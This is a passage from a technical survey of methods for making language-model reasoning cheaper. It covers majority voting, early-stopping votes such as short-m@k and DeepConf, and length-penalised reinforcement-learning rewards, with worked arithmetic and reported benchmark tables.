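Skipping the thinking provides only a minimum standard for hard mathematics with room for a long trace, most programming problems, and tasks where the model has to act repeatedly as the situation changes. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams whose members have different information and must communicate to deal with a bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. In the harder episodes, where several actions have to stay correct as the bomb changes, removing the thinking cut its success rate from 50.0% to 8.3%. A trained model could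 easily beat the score without thinking and still fall far short of what its base model can do.

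## Sampling several short answers and voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, can be much more accurate than a single full response, but it uses tokens to generate several attempts rather than shortening one.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and we draw three independent samples. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

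0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Tripling the tokens therefore gains 8.4 points, and five samples would give 83.7%. Two samples gain nothing if ties go to the earlier answer, because the second answer can never outvote the first. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting over three samples lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

On a question with many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If 40% of samples give the right answer and the other 60% scatter over a dozen wrong ones, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the right one.

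### Shared errors

The calculation uses the same 70% accuracy for every question, but real questions differ in difficulty. In another invented example, each sample is right 90% of the time on the easier 60% of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single sample is still right 70% of the time on average.

| Samples in the vote | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
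|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Three samples now gain 2.4 points instead of 8.4, and a very large vote does worse than a single sample. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result for two-way votes. If S is whatever the voters have in common (here, the question) and p(S) is a single voter's accuracy given S, then as the number of voters grows,

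P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

In the example, that limit is 40%.

Researchers often express shared errors as an effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the case of ρ = 0.3, where eight attempts amount to 2.6 independent ones. No number of attempts would amount to more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. (The formula describes how much the vote share varies, so it doesn't by itself say whether the vote settles on the right answer.) One might hope to reduce the correlation by prompting each attempt to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards. The same paper concludes that this doesn't work.

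Reasoning seems to make shared errors more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the weights and collected about 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning also reduced by a factor of 2.7 the number of questions on which a vote could change the outcome. Reasoning models may therefore gain less from voting than older results on ordinary language models suggest.

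*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than one sample on most of the hard science problems it tested. An operator who could detect those problems from the first few samples could skip the vote. The paper tried two signals for this, agreement among the samples and the model's uncertainty about each token, and neither worked. Agreement can't help much when the model's most common answer is wrong.

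### Stopping when the first samples finish

An ordinary vote has to wait for its longest sample. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, propose a vote that doesn't, which they call short-m@k:

1. Start k samples of the same question in parallel.
2. As soon as m of them have finished thinking, stop all the others.
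3. Take the majority answer among those m. If there is a tie, choose the tied answer with the shortest trace.

With m = 1 there is no vote, and the first sample to finish supplies the answer.

For example, if five traces would run to 4,000, 7,000, 10,000, 14,000 and 20,000 thinking tokens, short-1@5 saves tokens by stopping the other four when the first finishes at 4,000. Short-3@5 lets three finish and stops the other two at 10,000.

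| Method | Total thinking tokens | Wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One response, on average | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| short-1@5 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| short-3@5 | 41,000 | 10,000 |
| Majority vote over 5 | 55,000 | 20,000 |

Hassid and colleagues tested the method on six models, with 20 responses per question and up to about 32,000 tokens per response. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond and three sets of 30 competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). They first compared the shortest and longest of the 20 responses with one picked at random. These are the averages over the competition problems for the four larger models, with the length of the chosen trace in brackets:

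| Model | Random | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 47.7% (12,270) | 63.4% (7,083) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.5% (11,218) | 60.0% (5,791) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% (14,685) | 71.1% (10,109) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 78.2% (18,954) | 83.3% (12,750) | 58.9% (24,615) |

On GPQA-Diamond the shortest response did less for these models, from 0.4 points worse than a random one to 4.0 points better.

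The lengths in the table exclude the 19 traces that did not finish first. Running 20 copies of Nemotron until the first one finishes would use about 142,000 thinking tokens in total, more than eleven times as many as a single response.

Hassid and colleagues compared short-1@k with majority voting for k up to 10, counting the thinking tokens of every sample. With Nemotron, short-1@k reached 57% on the competition problems using about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed for the same accuracy, and it was more accurate at every token budget. With the other models, it was more accurate only up to a certain number of thinking tokens per question, about 45,000 for the Qwen distillation, 60,000 for QwQ and 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1. Majority voting was more accurate at larger budgets.

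With m = 3, the method beat majority voting at every budget on all four models, by about 2 points for QwQ at 80,000 tokens and about 4 for DeepSeek-R1 at 100,000. Both versions also reduced waiting time. With five samples, short-1@5 was almost 50% faster than majority voting on Nemotron and about 1.5 points more accurate, and short-3@5 was 33% faster on the Qwen distillation.

When samples have to be generated one at a time, Hassid and colleagues stop each new trace once it is longer than the longest of the m shortest traces finished so far. Suppose the five invented traces arrive in the order 10,000, 4,000, 20,000, 7,000 and 14,000. With m = 1, the first two finish and the other three stop at 4,000, for a total of 26,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 in parallel. With m = 3, the total is 51,000, only slightly less than the 55,000 of a full vote. The measured savings were also smaller than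 with parallel sampling, but both versions still beat majority voting at low budgets, and short-3@k also beat it at higher ones.

All these results compare one way of using many samples with another. A model trained to be brief usually writes less than a single response from its base model, and short-m@k can rarely run on so few tokens. With two samples of lengths L₁ and L₂, short-1@2 uses

2 × min(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + L₂ − |L₁ − L₂|

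On average, this is fewer tokens than one ordinary response only if the two lengths differ by more than the average length, which would require an extremely wide spread of lengths. Sampling full traces therefore extends the base model's accuracy-token curve to higher token counts, where a fair comparison gives the trained model several samples too. To compete at lower token counts, the base model has to vote over tightly capped traces or NoThinking responses.

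### Why the shorter trace is more often right

Hard questions need longer traces. When Hassid and colleagues split the competition problems into thirds by success rate, Nemotron averaged 5,700 thinking tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest. Yet within each third, right answers came from shorter traces than wrong ones. On the middle third, Nemotron averaged 11,400 tokens for right answers and 17,100 for wrong ones. The pattern disappeared on the hardest GPQA-Diamond questions, where three of the four models had slightly longer traces for right answers.

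The likely explanation is that short responses started on the right track, as Muennighoff and colleagues suggested for their model. Wrong traces from the Qwen distillation contained an average of 352 backtracking words, such as "wait" or "alternatively", compared with 95 in right ones. Longer traces have more room for such words, but in almost all cases the difference remained among traces of similar length.

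*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, across ten models, the share of a trace spent on failed branches predicts correctness better than length does. Editing traces to remove the failed branches also improved accuracy substantially. So failed branches cause some of the errors, by biasing the reasoning that follows them.

None of this means that shortening a given trace makes it better. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a short derivation of 5,000 tokens, which one sample in three finds and which gives the right answer 90% of the time. The other samples take 15,000 tokens and are right 60% of the time. A single sample is right 70% of the time, as in the first calculation. These are the results of three ways to use the model:

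| Method | Accuracy | Mean thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 3 | 78.4% | 35,000 |
| short-1@3 | 81.1% | 23,900 |
| One trace, cut at 5,000 | 63.3% | 5,000 |

Short-1@3 does better than truncation because at least one of its three samples uses the short derivation 70% of the time. Cutting a long trace at 5,000 tokens stops the model a third of the way through the long derivation, where I assume it has to guess.

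*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares traces that follow the same plan and differ only in wording. Among ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, but with the plan held fixed, the correlation was about zero. Most of the apparent harm from length therefore came from differences between long and short attempts other than length itself. Very short traces also do badly. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that on questions a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaks at or just below the average length of the model's correct answers and falls for shorter and longer traces.

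The link between trace length and accuracy also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, accuracy collapsed in the longest fifth of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and one of its distillations, but declined much less for QwQ-32B. The comparison pools different questions, so some of the collapse reflects question difficulty. Still, the weaker decline for QwQ fits its small gain from choosing the shortest response.

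### Fine-tuning on the short samples

If short samples are better, a developer could train a model to produce them on the first attempt. Hassid and colleagues tried this with the 1,000 questions that Muennighoff and colleagues had used to train s1. They drew ten responses to each question from QwQ-32B and built three training sets, one with the shortest response to each question, one with the longest, and one with a random response as a control. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on each set.

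| Model and training set | Competition problems | Thinking tokens | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, random | 56.3% | 17,729 | 62.5% |
| 32B, longest | 56.0% | 18,094 | 63.7% |
| 32B, shortest | 57.9% | 16,706 | 64.8% |
| 7B, random | 18.2% | 24,686 | 39.1% |
| 7B, longest | 16.8% | 25,586 | 38.5% |
| 7B, shortest | 18.0% | 23,256 | 40.3% |

Training on the shortest responses reduced thinking by about 6% in both models. Accuracy on the competition problems rose by 1.6 points in the larger model and didn't improve in the smaller one. With only 90 problems, 1.6 points could easily be noise.

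Choosing the shortest of 20 samples from QwQ itself gave a trace 31% shorter than average, so fine-tuning transferred only a small part of this reduction. One reason may be that a short trace records a good choice of approach without showing how to recognise one on a new problem. However, unlike in concise self-training, the Qwen2.5 models learned from another model's responses, which were selected for length alone, not correctness. The trained model's clear advantage is that it needs only one response per question.

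### Stopping samples with low confidence

DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, drops samples during generation when the model seems unsure. It scores each position in the trace by

C = −(1/k) Σ log P(j)

where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens at that position. The score is high when the model is confident, because one token then takes nearly all the probability and the logarithms of the others are large and negative. DeepConf averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and works as follows:

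1. Generate 16 complete traces and record the lowest window average in each.
2. Set a threshold from these. The strict version uses the level that only the best 10% reach, and the lenient version the level that 90% reach.
3. Generate further traces, and stop any whose window average falls below the threshold.
4. Hold a vote among the traces that pass, weighted by confidence. Stop sampling when one answer has 95% of the weight or the number of traces reaches a cap.

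These are results for the strict version with a cap of 512 traces:

| Model and benchmark | One response | Vote over 512 | DeepConf | Tokens saved against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 83.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.4% | 64.5% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
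| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

The savings are large because a vote over 512 traces uses so many tokens. In the row with the 85% saving, DeepConf still used about 1.6 million tokens per question, nearly 80 times as many as one response. The warm-up alone takes 16 full traces. Some of the saving comes from ending the vote once the answers agree, which a plain majority vote could also do.

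It is less certain that using confidence to filter or weight answers improves the vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering can reduce accuracy when a model is confident but wrong. In one test on finished traces, keeping only the most confident tenth lowered gpt-oss-120b's HMMT score from 92.9% to 88.9%. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with 128 traces per question, similar filters hardly changed the vote's result except when they discarded 90% of the traces. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Plain majority voting is therefore a reasonable default for a baseline.

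### Samples that change nothing

A vote usually draws the same number of samples for every question, but most questions need fewer. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested four models on seven benchmarks, with up to 128 samples per question. They found the smallest number of samples per question that gave the best overall accuracy on each benchmark, then the smallest number that gave the best accuracy on each individual question. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the average question needed only 6% of the number for the whole benchmark. Across all the majority-vote results, this average ranged from 6% to 50%.

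One sample is enough for a question if every sample would be right or every sample would be wrong, and one is best if voting lowers accuracy. When every question gets the same number of samples, a minority of questions raise that number for all the rest, because their accuracy climbs slowly towards 100% as samples are added.

These per-question numbers come from the answer key, so an operator without one has to estimate them. Wang, Zhang and Wang train a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations before generation starts. It more than halved latency and memory use and changed accuracy by less than 2%. *Seer Self-Consistency* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much answers from a fast mode vary, then draws more full samples on the questions where they seem likely to help. The paper reports using up to 47% fewer tokens. *DeepPrune* (2025) trains a judge model to spot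 unfinished traces that are likely to reach the same answer, and lets at most 20 from the largest such group finish. A vote with a fixed number of samples is therefore a weak version of the baseline, much as a single global token limit is a weak version of budget forcing.

### New samples or further revision

Extra tokens can also be used to revise one answer. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared this with voting on five models, using AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Each model made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, either independently or with each attempt building on the ones before. Revision did better in 43 of 45 settings. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

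The cap probably explains much of this. A limit of 4,096 tokens is short for an AIME problem, and when an independent attempt reaches it, the next attempt has to start from scratch. A successive attempt can continue the unfinished work, so the model effectively gets one trace of up to 24,576 tokens. The budgets were also only upper limits, so the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens.

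The result reverses when models have room to finish reasoning. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Gemini 2.5 at full thinking length. For the same number of solutions, independent sampling was more accurate than sequential sampling on both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

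Three explanations for the gap were tested, and the best supported is that a model explores less when it sees its earlier answers. Successive solutions were more alike than independent ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually wrote under 2,000 thinking tokens per attempt. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735, in its seventh and eighth attempts, with almost the same argument. The vote itself wasn't the main cause, because voting over the successive answers as well didn't close the gap. The longer prompt wasn't the main cause either, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy unchanged.

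Independent sampling used more tokens in this comparison because the later attempts were so short. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) fixes the budget at 16,000 tokens and still finds that, on three small distilled models, parallel samples are about 22% more accurate than one trace extended with "Wait". Together, the results suggest letting a trace finish and using any remaining tokens for a new attempt.

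### When answers can't be compared

A vote can't choose between programs, since two correct ones rarely match, but programs can at least run. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, drew three programs for each of 100 competition problems from five models, which makes 500 cases. They compared several ways to choose one of the three:

| Method | Correct submissions out of 500 |
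|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| The same model reads all three and picks one | 376 |
| As above, but the first program counts if the model picks none | 437 |
| The program that passes most of the public examples | 453 |
| At least one of the three is correct | 457 |

The public examples came with the problem, so using them to choose a program took no further tokens, and this found a correct program in nearly every case where one had been sampled. Letting the model choose did worse than a single attempt, mostly because it often returned no usable choice. In mathematics, where a vote was possible, the model's choice with the same fallback gave 186 correct answers and a vote over three gave 182, a difference well within noise. The vote used 12–21% fewer tokens.

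When a problem comes without examples, a model can write tests, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did for Gu and colleagues, but the tokens it uses should count toward the total. Essays and summaries can't be checked by running them, so a judge has to read every sample. Of the methods here, only short-1@k needs neither a comparison nor a judge, because it takes whichever sample finishes thinking first. Hassid and colleagues tested it only on competition mathematics and multiple-choice science, and in prose the first sample to finish may simply be the one whose reasoning covered less.

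## Training the model to be brief

When Hassid and colleagues picked the shortest of 20 responses, they got one the model could already write but usually didn't. Reinforcement learning can make the model write short responses like this more often on its first attempt. The developer does this by changing the reward, and small differences in how the reward treats length can have large effects on accuracy.

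### One group of four responses

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then makes responses that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. A length penalty changes the scores used in this calculation.

In this hypothetical group of responses, A, B and C are correct and D is wrong. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a correct response's reward for every 1,000 tokens, and a wrong response always scores 0. Each cell shows the reward, then the advantage.

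| Response | Tokens | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 2,000 | 1.0 / +0.58 | 0.9 / +0.85 | 0.8 / +1.18 |
| B, right | 4,000 | 1.0 / +0.58 | 0.8 / +0.57 | 0.6 / +0.51 |
| C, right | 6,000 | 1.0 / +0.58 | 0.7 / +0.28 | 0.4 / −0.17 |
| D, wrong | 5,000 | 0 / −1.73 | 0 / −1.70 | 0 / −1.52 |

Without a penalty, the three correct responses have the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the shorter ones. With the smaller penalty, A's advantage is three times C's. With the larger penalty, C's reward falls below the group average, so training makes C less likely even though it is correct.

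Dividing by the standard deviation can make the size of the penalty irrelevant. Suppose the group contains only A, B and C, so every response is right. With the smaller penalty the rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and with the larger one they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. After the division, the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both cases, and they would be the same with a penalty a hundred times smaller. Arora and Zanette (2025) point out this problem in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. When they trained a model with the division, its responses quickly became much shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. They therefore leave out the division and subtract from each score the average of the other responses' scores.

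### Four designs for the reward

Arora and Zanette compare each right response with the other right responses to the same question:

reward = 1 − α·σ((L − mean) / SD) if right, 0 if wrong

Here L is the response's length, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct responses' lengths. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since α is below 1, a correct response always scores higher than a wrong one, regardless of length. Correct responses of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 tokens get the same rewards as ones of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, so responses aren't penalised just because a question needs a long solution.

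Training two small distilled models on about 3,200 problems, with eight responses to each, took around 20 hours. With the length penalty α set to 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by one point. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by two points. But responses on both benchmarks also became shorter with α at 0, so some of the reduction came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Compared with that control, an α of 0.2 cut tokens by 22% on AIME and 77% on GSM8K.

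Arora and Zanette write that the model learns when to stop thinking, but their reward doesn't require that. Response A could be shorter than C because it stopped as soon as it had the answer, or because it took a more direct route. Every token in A gets the same advantage, so training favours both behaviours.

L1, a model by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, takes a target length from the prompt. They add "Think for n tokens." to each training question, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and use the reward

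reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − α·|n − L|

With α set to 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. This should teach the model to match the requested length. If the prompt asks for 3,000 tokens on a question that needs 300, the model gets a higher reward for padding its output to 3,000 than for stopping at 300.

They then trained this model, L1-Exact, further to produce L1-Max, which treats n as a limit:

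reward = clip(α(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1) if right, 0 if wrong

The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. With the same α, a correct response earns 0.5 if it ends exactly at the limit and 0.8 if it ends 1,000 tokens early, so the reward again favors stopping early or compressing the reasoning.

L1-Exact follows length instructions much better than the untrained models that ignored limits in their prompts. Its average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the target, but responses that are too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%. L1-Exact was trained on mathematics, and its average length was off by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. L1 also beat budget forcing in Aggarwal and Welleck's tests. L1-Max was about as accurate as a control trained with the same 4,000-token cap but no target length, and L1-Exact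 was about one point worse.

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, a hard generation limit. A response scores 1 if the right answer appears within the first L tokens and 0 otherwise, even if the right answer appears later. The prompt also includes the limit. A response that finishes within the limit gains nothing by being shorter. The model should therefore learn to finish before the limit, by dropping rechecks or reasoning in fewer steps.

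A limit far below the model's usual length would leave few responses with any reward, so Hou and colleagues tighten it in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. These are the averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
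| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-Qwen after further reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen itself had learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses, so it probably still had easy gains to make from reinforcement learning, which could hide a loss from the limit. DeepScaleR and QwQ had already made those gains. Hou and colleagues also chose to accept some loss, keeping the shortest checkpoint whose score on older AIME problems fell by no more than 10% in relative terms. Tightening the limit in stages helped DeepScaleR, which scored only 61.7% when trained at 2,000 tokens from the start, but made little difference to QwQ.

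In LACONIC, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, the developer sets a budget B for the average response, and the strength of the penalty adjusts itself. The reward is

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − λ·max((L − B)/B, 0)

After each batch, with average length L̄, the multiplier λ changes by

λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1)

where η sets the speed of adjustment. With B at 2,000, a batch that averages 2,600 tokens raises λ by 0.3η. When batches come in under budget, λ falls, and once it reaches 0, training is ordinary GRPO again. A ceiling on λ stops a long right response from scoring less than a short wrong one. The "max" matters too. Without it, a response earned more for every token it saved below the budget, and outputs collapsed to almost nothing early in training.

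With a budget of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC shortened DeepScaleR's average response on four benchmarks from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Only the average length has to meet the budget, so the model could use more tokens on harder questions. It averaged 3,976 on AIME and 1,556 on MATH. With a budget of 1,000, responses averaged 1,643 tokens and accuracy fell to 47.1%. Like ThinkPrune, LACONIC should teach the model to finish within the budget, but a response that runs slightly over loses only part of its reward.

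These are the rewards that each design would give the four invented responses:

| Design | A, right, 2,000 | B, right, 4,000 | C, right, 6,000 | D, wrong, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| L1-Exact, target 4,000 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| L1-Max, limit 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| ThinkPrune, limit 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| LACONIC, B = 4,000, λ = 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

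### Training without a length penalty

Concise self-training needs no reward formula. As a baseline for their own method, Arora and Zanette sampled eight solutions to each problem and fine-tuned the models on the shortest correct one. The fine-tuned models appeared to do worse than the base model with hard truncation. A variant using DPO, which trains on pairs of short and long correct solutions, did no better.

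The choice of training data may be part of the reason. Of about 3,200 problems, only 2,200 had usable solutions from the smaller model and 2,500 from the larger one. The rest presumably had no right answer among the eight samples, so the hardest quarter or so were left out of training. Fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate the chosen solutions, but it has no negative advantage to make wrong or long ones less likely. Still, the method can work, as Lorup's Concise-9B shows. In principle, imitating short solutions could teach a model to stop sooner or to compress, since a short solution may do both.

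Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, train a model to answer from less reasoning. Their method, TRSD, works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, writes a full trace and an answer.
2. A program cuts the trace at a random point, anywhere from the beginning to the end.
3. The model in training, the student, reads only the part before the cut.
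4. An update moves the student's probabilities for the answer tokens towards those of the teacher, which has read the whole trace.

The loss is

KL(p_teacher(answer | question, full trace) ‖ p_student(answer | question, cut trace))

where KL measures how far the second probability distribution is from the first. On the pens question, the student might see only "Twelve pens make four groups of three" and have to match the teacher's near-certainty about £8. The method uses no answer key, so the student also learns to reproduce the teacher's wrong answers.

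Silvestri and Cetin trained Qwen3-4B separately on several sets of problems. These are its accuracies before and after training, with a forced answer at each thinking limit:

| Thinking limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Dolci Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3% / 63.5% | 21.2% / 25.8% | 9.3% / 11.8% |
| 512 | 83.2% / 92.1% | 45.4% / 58.0% | 11.5% / 15.5% |
| 2,048 | 93.6% / 93.8% | 80.8% / 85.6% | 17.2% / 19.9% |
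| 8,192 | 94.5% / 93.6% | 91.4% / 91.2% | 34.2% / 24.2% |

Some of the 37-point gain at 128 tokens on GSM8K may come from the trained model answering cleanly after a forced stop, where untrained models often go on reasoning. The rest would be an improvement in answering from partial work.

The trained model lost 10 points on Dolci Math at the largest budget, although Silvestri and Cetin say that the trained models preserve the original accuracy at the largest budgets. Its accuracy barely rose between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, while the original model's rose by 11 points. Silvestri and Cetin also report that TRSD models write shorter traces when nothing cuts them off, even though the training loss covers only the answer. On Dolci Math, the trained model may have stopped reasoning too early. The results also depend on the training problems. A version trained on GSM8K gained 5 points on Dolci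 Math at the full budget and lost 5 on MATH-500.

### What crude penalties cost

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a simplified version of their method that applied a single length penalty to the whole response. It cut R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average length by over 56%, from 9,775 tokens to 4,251, and lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 83.4% to 79.5%. They conclude that such a penalty removes essential steps along with redundant ones.

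But average accuracy over the five benchmarks in the same test rose from 47.7% to 48.6%, helped by a 6.2-point gain on the harder OlympiadBench. The untrained model is a poor reference here because reinforcement learning can improve accuracy by itself. A version trained with no length penalty, but with extra rewards for useful steps, averaged 52.5% and did better on all five benchmarks. This suggests that the penalty reduced accuracy more than the comparison with the untrained model shows, although the step rewards could explain some of the gap.

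Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, include a cleaner control, the same model after reinforcement learning without a length penalty. Their own method, DDCA, adjusts the penalty to the question's difficulty. Each cell gives accuracy, with mean tokens in brackets, and the average covers four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
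| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 81.2% (1,683) | 21.9% (12,158) | 65.0% (6,612) |
| No length penalty | 85.1% (1,921) | 25.0% (11,202) | 68.1% (6,061) |
| Fixed penalty | 76.1% (421) | 23.3% (10,160) | 64.6% (4,747) |
| DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 26.5% (9,616) | 68.5% (4,908) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, untrained | 86.9% (1,700) | 31.1% (8,301) | 72.5% (4,522) |
| No length penalty | 87.2% (1,424) | 30.8% (7,994) | 72.5% (4,182) |
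| Fixed penalty | 77.2% (224) | 27.5% (6,437) | 68.3% (2,981) |
| DDCA | 86.9% (672) | 29.8% (6,109) | 72.2% (3,095) |

The fixed penalty hurt accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where DeepScaleR's responses shrank to 224 tokens and its accuracy was 10 points below the control's. The fixed-penalty version used standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this probably contributed. On easy questions the model often gets every response right, so the rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes the advantages as large under a small penalty as under a large one.

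### Why hard questions suffer

The harm on hard questions has a different cause. Peng and colleagues work out the advantage of a right response under a fixed penalty of γ per token, before any division by the standard deviation. Rearranged, their result is

advantage = (1 − p)(1 − γM) − γ(L − M)

where p is the share of responses that are right and M is the average length of the right ones. The second term compares the response with other right responses. The first is the bonus for being right, which would be 1 − p without the penalty. The penalty multiplies this bonus by 1 − γM, so the bonus shrinks as right responses get longer.

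With a penalty of 0.10 per 1,000 tokens, the bonus for a right answer keeps 90% of its size on an easy question whose right responses average 1,000 tokens, but only 20% on a hard question whose right responses average 8,000. Training therefore encourages right answers least on hard questions, where the model most needs to find them.

Dividing by the standard deviation undoes some of this. If only one response in the group is correct, its advantage after the division is the same with or without the penalty, as long as its reward stays above 0. But if two of four responses are correct, with 6,000 and 9,000 tokens, the rewards are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.125. The longer correct response has a below-average reward, so training discourages a correct solution to a question that the model gets wrong half the time.

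A hard limit has a similar effect. If a question can't be solved within the limit, every response scores 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that question. It still learns to be brief from easier questions, and it may apply that brevity to the hard ones.

The results mostly fit this account. After ThinkPrune's three stages, QwQ-32B lost 6.3 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on MATH-500. The number of wrong answers rose by nearly 30% on both, though, and the point loss was larger on AIME because the original model made far more errors there. After training with LACONIC, DeepScaleR lost 4.0 points on AIME and 0.3 on MATH.

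The penalty may not have caused all of this. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also trained DeepScaleR with plain GRPO, and that control lost 9.2 points on AIME while its responses became a third shorter on average. They capped training responses at about 4,000 tokens, half the original model's average on AIME. Zavidnyi and colleagues found much the same with their 8,000-token cap. AIME has only 30 problems, so LACONIC's advantage over the control could be noise, but a low cap can clearly do a lot of harm without any penalty.

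### Adjusting the penalty to the difficulty

One remedy is to measure length against other right responses to the same question, as Arora and Zanette do. Since α limits how much a long solution can lose, the bonus for a right answer can't shrink to almost nothing. Li and colleagues set a target for each question at the median length of its right responses, and penalise only the excess:

penalty = λ(L − target) / target

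If right responses to a question typically take 9,000 tokens, a response of 9,000 loses nothing.

They then divide the penalty among the steps of the trace, which are blocks of about 350 tokens. They measure how much each step raises the model's log-probability of the right answer, and give the largest share of the penalty to the steps that raise it least. Once the model has found the answer, further checks can hardly raise that probability, so a large part of the penalty should fall on those checks. It also falls on dead ends earlier in the trace. The method should therefore teach the model both to stop once it has the answer and to leave out steps that don't help. The model averaged 53.4% accuracy with 4,676 tokens when the same total penalty was spread evenly over the steps, and reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens when the penalty was weighted.

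DDCA reduces the pressure on questions that the model often gets wrong. It computes separate advantages for correctness and length, and combines them as

advantage = A_correct − β·p·(s − average s of the other right responses)

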